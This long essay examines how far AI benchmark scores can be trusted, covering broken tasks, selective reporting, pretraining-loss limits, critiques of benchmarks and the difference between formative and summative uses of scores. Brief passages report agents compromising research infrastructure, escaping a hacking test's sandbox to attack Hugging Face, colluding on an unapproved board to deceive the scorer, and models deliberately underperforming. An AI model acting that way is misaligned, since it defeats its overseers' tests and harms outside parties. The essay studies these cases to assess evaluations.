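A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so roughly ten points or more must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task when the test checks too little to catch an incomplete fix, which human reviewers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Such tests make progress look larger than it is, though overly strict tests have the opposite effect. Neither the 80.3% nor a simple correction to it is reliable without reviewing the tasks.

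### What developers say they want to measure

OpenAI introduced GDPval on 25 September 2025 as a test of professional work in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the aim is to "transparently communicate progress" on how AI can help people. The research paper, *GDPval* (2025), argues that testing models directly could give earlier warning than economic statistics, which are slow to register a new technology because companies first have to change their rules and habits.

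*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) based its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It reports that leading models improved roughly linearly and were approaching experts. Axios covered the result in 2025 under the title *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, though the article's opening says more carefully that bots are "gaining on us".

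The detailed results supported the opening better than the headline. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won against professionals on 14% of plain-text tasks, 46% of tasks with PDFs and 48% of tasks with presentations. It won less than half the time in all three formats, and a company that wants slides should expect quite different results from the same model than one that wants plain text.

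Burnell and Kelly of Google DeepMind say in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (17 March 2026) that it is hard to know how close AGI is because of "a lack of empirical tools" for evaluating general intelligence. They propose a framework based on cognitive abilities and a public competition to build the tests.

An earlier DeepMind framework shows how difficult this is. It defines "Expert AGI" as matching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The makers of two popular exams, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, said they wanted to measure progress towards Expert AGI. Baack and colleagues object that the framework does not specify who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks are enough. Those questions would remain open even if a model did better than 90% of students on both exams.

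Other researchers at the company have argued for measuring weaknesses as well. Two months before the AGI post, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) described leading models as "jagged", meaning they reach expert level on hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The paper proposed publishing a profile of that unevenness. Burnell worked on both documents, so the two aims need not compete, though a profile is much harder to summarize in a headline than a single level.

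Anthropic's most recent statement concerns a measure that most customers have never heard of. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining loss over time on 4 December. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure the loss, evaluators take text the model has not seen and look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

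loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, though real text is never that predictable.

Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's curve in November. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems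 and write code.

A limit on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki had been open about the measure's problems too. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the OpenAI post names four:

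- Results are hard to compare between companies.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on.
- It misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat on this test. A developer trying to stay under a limit would want its model to look worse, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that developers will make their models look better. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

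### The weaknesses developers publish elsewhere

Developers often publish their models' weaknesses, but usually outside the launch announcement. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the announcement and a caution about reliability in the system card.

The two kinds of document also use high scores differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, explains that companies' safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of part of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. A higher success rate among those who had the model's help is a safety concern for the company.

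*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk. A test can support such a limit only if the model fails part of it, so Astra's perfect score on a hacking test does not support one.

OpenAI's reports on its own research give more detail about failures than its launch posts do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It also says that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and describes how agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, which led to a pause in some training.

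OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), aimed to show where agents' performance "remains uneven". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Research task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated how often agents finished different kinds of work without human help. The estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

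These numbers show both progress and limitations. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put both in one headline, adding that agents "stumble on core software engineering". Both parts of the headline are fair, because the rise over seven months is large but agents still failed or needed help in more than half of the tasks in each time band.

Some of the rise could come from a change in what researchers ask agents to do. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This is plausible because OpenAI had reported in September that monitoring was among the uses that grew most from January to August. Success rates for each kind of task over time would show how much of the doubling reflects better agents.

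These reports are closer to limitation tests than launch announcements are, because they show where the agents fail and how often people step in. But they are not neutral, because OpenAI also uses them to argue that companies should have to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic took a similar position in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Its stated aim is to "illuminate the pace of progress for the public".

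### Why announcements are selective

Marketing is the obvious explanation for selective reporting, which can mislead readers even when every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 tests, each as likely to favour one as the other. On average, the developer's model will win ten. If the developer publishes only those ten, readers will see its model win every time. The chance of having at least five wins to publish is over 99%.

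Some of the evidence on how developers choose and label evaluations is best explained by marketing. Labels such as "Cost-efficient Intelligence" describe a product's selling point more than what a coding test measures. Developers also kept highlighting Humanity's Last Exam after a FutureHouse audit reported errors in its answers, and more than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 came after the audit. However, developers might have kept using it because everyone else did, which would allow comparison.

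Missing results, such as the lack of a GDPval score for Astra, are harder to interpret. The reason could be a disappointing score or the work involved, since trained reviewers have to grade the answers. OpenAI itself describes the approach as "resource-intensive".

Differences between products explain some of the variety. The 2025 study covered models that generate text, code, images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a developer to report an image generator's score on a mathematics contest. These differences can explain why many benchmarks had only one user, but not why companies gave one benchmark several names.

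Saturation explains much of the turnover in benchmarks. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, developers moved to SWE-bench Pro as models approached the ceiling of the older test. The popularity rankings from Baack and colleagues show the same pattern across types of model. Open-weight developers let people download the finished model, while fully open-source developers release more of what went into it.

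| Benchmark | Rank, closed models | Rank, open-weight | Rank, fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 4 | Not ranked |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 7 | Not ranked |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 | Not ranked |
| MATH | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| MMLU | 35 | 6 | 1 |

MMLU, the oldest of the popular general exams, ranked first for fully open-source models and 35th for closed ones. Saturation would produce this pattern if the closed models were generally stronger, because MMLU could still distinguish between weaker models after it had stopped distinguishing between the strongest. Only ten of the 139 releases were fully open-source, so the rankings in the last column are rough.

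Safety tests are most likely absent because the documents have different readers. A customer wants to know what a model can do, while a regulator or safety researcher will look for the system card. Splitting the material this way is reasonable, but it leaves readers to find what they need in separate documents, and a customer whose agent handles email needs to know about prompt injection as much as any regulator does.

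Companies also withhold results that would help their competitors, which can hide progress as well as failure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that publishing OpenAI's loss curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

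## How critics argue from benchmarks and from failures

*Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post from 2026, describes an analysis in which AI models beat people on a standard set of questions about X-rays without seeing any X-rays. A high score on that test is therefore little evidence that a model can read an X-ray. A model that guesses well without the picture might still read the picture well, but testing that requires questions that nobody can answer without looking.

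Some criticisms concern a test, which may not measure the ability its makers say it does. Others concern a system, which may lack an ability that people credit it with. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model that can read X-rays passes a faulty test 95% of the time, and a model that can't passes 90% of the time. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it should, after seeing it pass, put the chance that it can read X-rays at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The pass barely changes the estimate, and discovering the test's fault is no reason to lower it to 10%.

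### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

The best-known criticism of tests is from 2021. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

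1. Every benchmark consists of particular data and a particular way of scoring, so it is finite and reflects its makers' choices.
2. A general ability, such as understanding language, covers an open-ended range of situations.
3. A test of such an ability should at least have tasks that its makers chose systematically, for example from a theory of the ability.
4. The makers of the leading general benchmarks chose tasks largely by what was available.
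5. High scores on those benchmarks therefore don't measure general ability.

The evidence for the fourth step is good. The makers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped some because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The resulting benchmark did not systematically cover skills such as handling negation. ImageNet took its categories from an existing dictionary-like database, so they range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In 2011, 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China.

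Raji and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that no dataset could measure general ability. A dataset's finite size isn't enough to establish this, since a pollster can estimate the opinions of a whole country from 1,000 people drawn at random from a known population. The more serious obstacle, which a longer test would not remove, is that nobody has a list of all the situations in which people use language, so nobody can draw a random sample of them or calculate how far off the result might be.

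Combining many different tests helps, though Raji and colleagues reject it as a solution. They write that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms", and GLUE was already a collection of tasks. Still, if a model does well on 40 tests that different people wrote for different purposes, it will probably do well on a similar 41st, and evaluators can check this by holding some tests back. The study of 56 benchmarks found that models' rankings largely agree across subjects, which makes such forecasts more reliable.

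Even a broad collection of tests provides little evidence about abilities it leaves out. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, are roughly level on Epoch AI's index but far apart on its staff tasks. Results from a wide range of tests can support the claim that one model is generally better than another, but they are weaker support for the claim that a model has general ability, because the tests may omit what matters to the user.

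Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores over many tasks, drawing on the researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. An average of the two scores is hard to interpret because the same accuracy means something different for each task.

The argument works well against a claim Microsoft made in January 2021. Its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE's eight English-language tasks could not support that claim. The argument doesn't show that DeBERTa was bad at language, and Raji and colleagues don't say it was. They accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks, but for broader questions they recommend other methods, including audits, error analysis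 and ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system to see what it contributed.

### How benchmark makers support their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark makers argue that their tests measure what they are supposed to. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A search for mentions of benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189. An AI model screened those down to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered a list of questions about each.

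| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers define the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| The makers give evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| The makers compare models with people | 32.4% |
| At least some tasks come from random sampling | 17.1% |
| The makers use error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| All tasks come from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
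| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when benchmark makers gave a definition, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Easily available data can also bias a test in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems won't predict how it does with large, awkward numbers.

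The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. The low figure for statistical tests is probably reliable, since a reader can see whether a paper reports any, but it is harder to judge whether a definition is contested.

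The other 46.6% of benchmarks came with no evidence of validity. Some of them may still be valid, but readers have less reason to trust them until someone checks.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was problems with benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later. The researchers started with the museum paper, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, cheating and a heavy focus on English text.

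Eriksson and colleagues searched for criticism and left out most papers that introduce new benchmarks, which they acknowledge as a central limitation. This is a sensible way to collect objections, but it cannot show how common the problems are, just as a test built from a model's failures cannot show how often the model fails.

One model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later.

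GPT-4 had probably memorised the answers to the old Codeforces problems, so they were a poor measure of its ability. The new problems were a better test, and GPT-4 failed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor could draw a conclusion about its ability as well as about the original test.

Other faults make models look worse than they are:

| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Old Codeforces problems | Too high |
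| An accidental clue | Chest drains in X-rays | Too high |
| A strict answer format | 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require one | Too low if the model knows the answer but gets the format wrong |
| Wrong answers in the key | Humanity's Last Exam | Too low for a strong model |
| Deliberate underperformance | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when researchers prompted them to hide dangerous abilities | Too low |

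Someone who learns only that a benchmark is flawed can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

### Fodor's case that scores hide a lack of competence

In *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), Fodor argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general competence, and that other methods show that large language models lack it. He offers separate evidence for each claim.

Much of the evidence about tests concerns whether models have memorised the answers and whether scores are relevant to real tasks. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Of 19 interviewees who had used benchmarks to make decisions about AI, most doubted that the scores had much to do with real tasks. Fodor objects that FrontierMath checks only the final answer to each problem, so a model could in principle reach the right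 answer through bad reasoning.

A weaker argument about tests uses results from the science test GPQA. Experts beat non-experts by a wider margin on the hardest questions than on the easier ones, but language models scored about the same on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that models work differently from people and may rely on superficial shortcuts. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the models' method is superficial, since a calculator is also about as accurate at long multiplication as at short multiplication.

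Fodor cites tests that researchers designed to be difficult for models as evidence that the systems lack competence. In tests of whether a model can work out what someone falsely believes, GPT-4 scored 0% on two of five variants and nearly 100% on slightly different ones. The older model BERT solved logic problems almost perfectly when researchers generated them the same way as its training examples. When they sampled the same space of problems differently, its accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance.

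Another experiment tested whether models' answers depend on the working they write first. Researchers inserted a mistake near the beginning of the working, and on seven of eight tasks the model still gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time. If the answer had depended on the working, the mistake should have changed it more often. Fodor concluded that models learn shortcuts that suit the test and miss the structure of the problem. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were then too new for much independent evaluation, but Fodor saw strong reasons to doubt that they had overcome this limitation.

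Fodor warned that o3's high score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles was unreliable because OpenAI had trained the model on the public examples. The model's later score of 3% on the next version supports that warning. Results on Epoch AI's staff tasks also support the general warning that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good performance on real work, since models with excellent scores still fell short of an employee's standard.

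The doubts about reasoning models have held up much less well. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, dozens of them by the time of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A critic could attribute GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath to skilful guessing, since those answers are short, but a proof sets out every step for others to check. The models also could not have memorised these proofs, because none existed before. Astra also learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Models that could only repeat familiar patterns would have failed at both the proofs and the games.

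Fodor might answer that these systems still use shortcuts rather than reasoning properly, that is, modelling the structure of a problem and working through it. Success on a task doesn't settle how a model achieved it. But shortcuts mattered because they were expected to fail on new problems. If they work on unproved theorems and unfamiliar games, calling them shortcuts is a poor reason to expect failure there.

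The evidence of failure is also old, since most of it comes from BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fodor usually names the model in each experiment but draws a conclusion about "LLMs" in general, which include every model released since.

### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected to this habit when BERT was still the usual subject. Underclaiming is Bowman's term for stating less ability than the evidence supports. The main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who wrote a simple program that added text to reading-comprehension questions. The additions fooled leading systems but not people. Newer systems did much better on the same altered questions:

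| System | Year | Original questions | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Errors on the first altered set fell from 61 points out of 100 to 31 in two years. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks. In 2020, an award-winning paper by Linzen used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

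A less obvious version arose because careful research takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. This lag can badly mislead someone reviewing the literature, who will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

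Some papers also cited a philosophical argument as if it were a finding about how particular models perform. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But it can't be used to predict how well a model will translate or summarise.

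Bowman argues that underclaiming does three kinds of harm. First, researchers waste time on problems that newer systems have already solved, and the field loses credibility. Second, researchers lose influence over people who use AI now. Suppose a company finds that its software for screening job applications works well for its purposes. If a researcher says the software doesn't understand language, the company may ignore the same researcher's later, accurate warning that the software is biased. Third, society is less prepared for more capable systems, because people who think the technology barely works have little reason to plan for its effects.

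Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a similar model. Bowman does not ask for the same details about successes, arguing that developers will try to preserve a success in the next model and remove a failure. That is usually true, but new models sometimes lose abilities, so reports of successes also need a model name and a date. *Against credulous AI hype* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which did significantly worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test that uses distracting material in long texts.

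Bowman presented underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. A reader of the draft accepted the criticisms of particular papers but thought that academics underclaim for more ordinary reasons, even in fields with no hype. The reader said that academics want existing methods to look bad so that their own look better, and want to show that their work solves a real problem. They also copy citations without checking them, which is why researchers still cite retracted papers.

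The reply fits some of Bowman's examples better than Bowman's own explanation does. One of the papers cited the 2017 failure and then presented a new system meant to overcome it, so it was probably not trying to dampen enthusiasm. Another reader pointed to Delphi, a model that makes ethical judgements. Its makers contrasted its 91% accuracy with 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 had reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples.

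Bowman largely agreed, and explained that the kinder account was partly meant to avoid alienating the researchers the paper criticised. Bowman added that much of the field's work now analyses existing models, so the researchers doing it have no new method to promote. The remedy depends on the motive. Researchers who underclaim to fight hype may stop when someone explains the harm, but if they do it to get papers published, reviewers will have to insist on up-to-date comparisons.

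### What critics want from evaluations

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants evaluators to borrow methods from psychology. In the abstract of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a December 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, Mitchell points out that AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle, in ways people don't, with real tasks that need those abilities. Mitchell attributes part of this gap to AI researchers neglecting sound experimental methods. Psychologists who study babies and animals have had to develop such methods because their subjects can't explain how they reached an answer.

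In 2026 Mitchell published six principles for evaluating cognitive abilities in AI, and discussed them in August on a podcast, Mitchell, Levin and Strogatz (2026), *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*. Another of Mitchell's 2026 papers is about the difference between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the ability behind it. Performance can overstate competence, as when a model solves a grid puzzle using a rule that happens to fit the examples. It can also understate competence, as when a shy toddler won't answer a stranger's questions.

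Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with relevance and independence. In 2023 they argued that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at, and added that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". The exam still has some value, since a model that failed it would be a worrying source of legal advice. But people who pass usually have other skills that the exam doesn't test, and nobody can assume that a model that passes has them too.

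In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, an undated discussion with Mitchell, Narayanan compares AI evaluation to the car industry before independent safety testing, when manufacturers checked their own products. Taken literally, the comparison is now too strong, because Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize all test models independently. But METR needed Anthropic's permission both to see the company's internal evidence and to publish it, whereas a crash tester can buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer.

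### When a predicted limit falls

Some sceptics have changed their minds quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Trying the new tools was enough to change Karpathy's mind, which shows how quickly an expert's judgement can go out of date, though one programmer's experience can't show how much agents had improved in general.

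*Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its author wrote down in mid-January. One forecast the length of software task that AI could complete half the time, and by early March it already looked too cautious. Another was that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. During the summer's run of new theorems, the author decided that it had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous. Even a prediction that specific can be hard to score, and a claim that AI "can't really reason" is much harder because its supporters may never have to say what would count against it.

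A commenter made a similar complaint about *Against credulous AI hype*, which argues that enthusiasts ignore evidence of fundamental limits. The commenter replied that prominent researchers had been confidently announcing such limits since the first language models, without "a great track record". The commenter accepted that this doesn't make the arguments wrong, but thought the post held optimistic claims to a higher standard than pessimistic ones.

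### One check for both kinds of claim

A reader can test a claim by asking how likely the result behind it would be if the claim were false. For example, the post *Against credulous AI hype* criticises a commentator for repeating the claim that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an imitation of Firefox without some critical defences, and Mythos nearly always relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those bugs, it fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

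Mythos scored 72% on an imitation of Firefox that lacked defences the real browser has. It might have done so even if it could not break into an up-to-date Firefox, so the score is weak evidence of a threat to ordinary users. The 71-point gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 under the same conditions is good evidence that Mythos is better at this kind of attack, because such a gap would be extremely unlikely if it were not.

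A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, calls the low score "clear evidence" that leading models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but says that a human-level score would not be evidence that they had reached it. These claims are inconsistent, because if a low score should make someone less confident that a system has general intelligence, a high score must make them at least slightly more confident.

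Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general intelligence. A system with general intelligence would pass the test 95% of the time, and a narrower one 30% of the time.

- After a fail, the reader's belief should fall to (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.70), or about 2%.
- After a pass, it should rise to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30), or about 44%.

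A pass more than doubles the reader's belief, though it is still far from proof, which may be what the author meant. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same benchmark in November 2026, anyone who had changed their view because they treated o3's 3% as strong evidence should have reversed much of that change.

A critic can still argue that practice on similar puzzles makes the high score less impressive. If practice would let a narrow system pass 80% of the time, the reader's belief rises only from 20% to 23% by the same calculation. But the critic needs evidence of how much the model practised and how much that helped, just as a developer who claims general intelligence needs evidence that a narrower system would have failed.

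## Using public scores to decide whether a system can be trusted

A reader who sees a good score can become a little more confident in a model without having to act on it. But a hospital considering dictation software has to install it or turn it down, and patients will suffer if the software gets doses wrong. A score can be accurate enough to help the supplier's engineers and still be a poor basis for the hospital's decision.

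In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven, writing about how to evaluate school courses, named the two uses. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are developing it, and summative evaluation judges whether the finished product works. A publisher does formative evaluation when it tries out a reading course in a few schools and rewrites the lessons that confuse children. If an education authority tests the finished course to decide whether to buy it, the evaluation is summative.

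### A compass and a certificate

*Compass and certificate*, by the Stanford computer scientist Koyejo, uses Scriven's distinction to explain why people who argue about AI benchmarks rarely change each other's minds. Koyejo describes a policy researcher who says that a high MMLU score proves almost nothing about fitness for real use, and a machine-learning researcher who replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. He thinks both are right, because the machine-learning researcher is defending benchmarks as a compass, which only has to show which direction is better, while the policy researcher is attacking them as a certificate, which would have to show that a system is good enough.

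Public scores can show which systems are better even if every score is too high. In the ImageNet re-test, accuracy fell but the ranking hardly changed. Koyejo takes this as proof that a ranking can hold up when the scores do not, but he doesn't treat it as a general rule, because the ranking can also change if some developers train for the test more than others. Comparing systems by their scores therefore still requires evidence that the ranking is sound, such as a re-test with new questions. To certify a system, evaluators need evidence that its score predicts how it will behave where people use it.

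Koyejo sorts uses of a score by who acts on it and by whether they read it as a direction or as a level.

| Who acts on the score | Reads it as a direction | Reads it as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the system | Is the new version better than the last? | Has it passed our own bar for release? |
| An outsider deciding whether to trust it | Which system ranks highest? | Is it safe to allow? |

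Formative uses tend to fall in the top left of this grid and summative ones in the bottom right, but the purpose of a use determines its type. A supplier that checks its software against a release standard is making a summative judgement, even if no outsider sees the result.

Koyejo's main complaint is that people move a score from one cell to another without any new evidence. Suppose the supplier's engineers change the dictation software, and the share of perfect notes rises from 88% to 91% on a set of clear recordings. That is a good reason to keep the change. The sales team then prints "91% accurate" in a brochure, and the hospital's managers assume that 91% of their own notes will be perfect, even though their wards are noisy and nobody has tested the software there.

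### Who pays for a wrong reading

Mistakes by the engineers and the managers also have different consequences. If the three-point gain was just luck, the engineers have wasted some work, but if the managers misread the brochure, the harm falls on patients, who had no part in choosing the test. Koyejo argues that developers can work with rough scores because their mistakes can usually be fixed and reach the public only if they go unnoticed in a later release decision.

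A test can harm outsiders before anyone reads its score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts how OpenAI agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym in July escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a hosting company that was not running the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

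Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest job of anyone who makes summative decisions. A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on its own staff or run a pilot before committing. Many of a regulator's tools, such as recalls and liability, work only after something has gone wrong. To act earlier, a regulator needs public evidence that others can compare and challenge, but once a rule sets a passing score, companies have a reason to aim for it. Koyejo also suggests keeping deployment controlled and reversible, which would let a regulator learn from a limited release much as a company learns from a pilot.

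### Nineteen people who use benchmarks

Koyejo supports this account with interviews he helped conduct and analyse. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States over Zoom in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. The group included professors, PhD students, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The interviewers followed a prepared guide but asked further questions when something interesting came up. They selected 521 passages from the transcripts and grouped them by theme.

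All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of what a model could do. In academia, a better score was often sufficient. One PhD student said the goal was "to just push the number higher", and the leader of an AI team said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark.

People working on products wanted more evidence than a benchmark score. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. A research scientist who wrote safety tests for a company got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready based on a benchmark. An AI engineer gave the example of several models that score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. A buyer might want to wait for 95%, but if people score 60% on the same questions, the models are already doing very well. The score alone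 isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

A research scientist said that informing society's response to AI requires knowing models' absolute capabilities, and that these are much harder to measure than relative ones. A PhD student building medical benchmarks had a similar problem because multiple-choice scores didn't reflect how models performed in a clinic, where doctors aren't given a list of options.

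Speech recognition was an exception. One interviewee was satisfied with its benchmarks because they count how many words a system gets wrong, which is close to what users care about. But the interviewee's ideal test would also have speakers of each language spend a couple of hours trying to make the system fail.

Bad scores carried more weight than good ones. After a sharp drop, a team could go looking for a bug, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This makes sense if the benchmark covers something every user needs. For example, software has to transcribe clear speech to be able to work on a noisy ward, but that ability alone may not be enough.

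Some interviewees did use benchmarks to make decisions. Hardy and colleagues marked ten passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only two as describing a result with no influence. These are counts of passages, so one interviewee could account for several.

Only three of the 19 participants came from policy, so the study can't establish what policymakers in general think. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, social media and recommendations from other participants. Only two were recorded as women, and relatively few had decided against using benchmarks. The interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons people gave, and those reasons don't depend on which models were leading in 2024.

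### Looking for the worst case

The hospital's safety officer wants what Burden and colleagues call assurance, but an average score provides little of it. A serious mistake can be so rare that it barely changes the average. Someone who wants to misuse a system can also pick the input most likely to work and keep trying.

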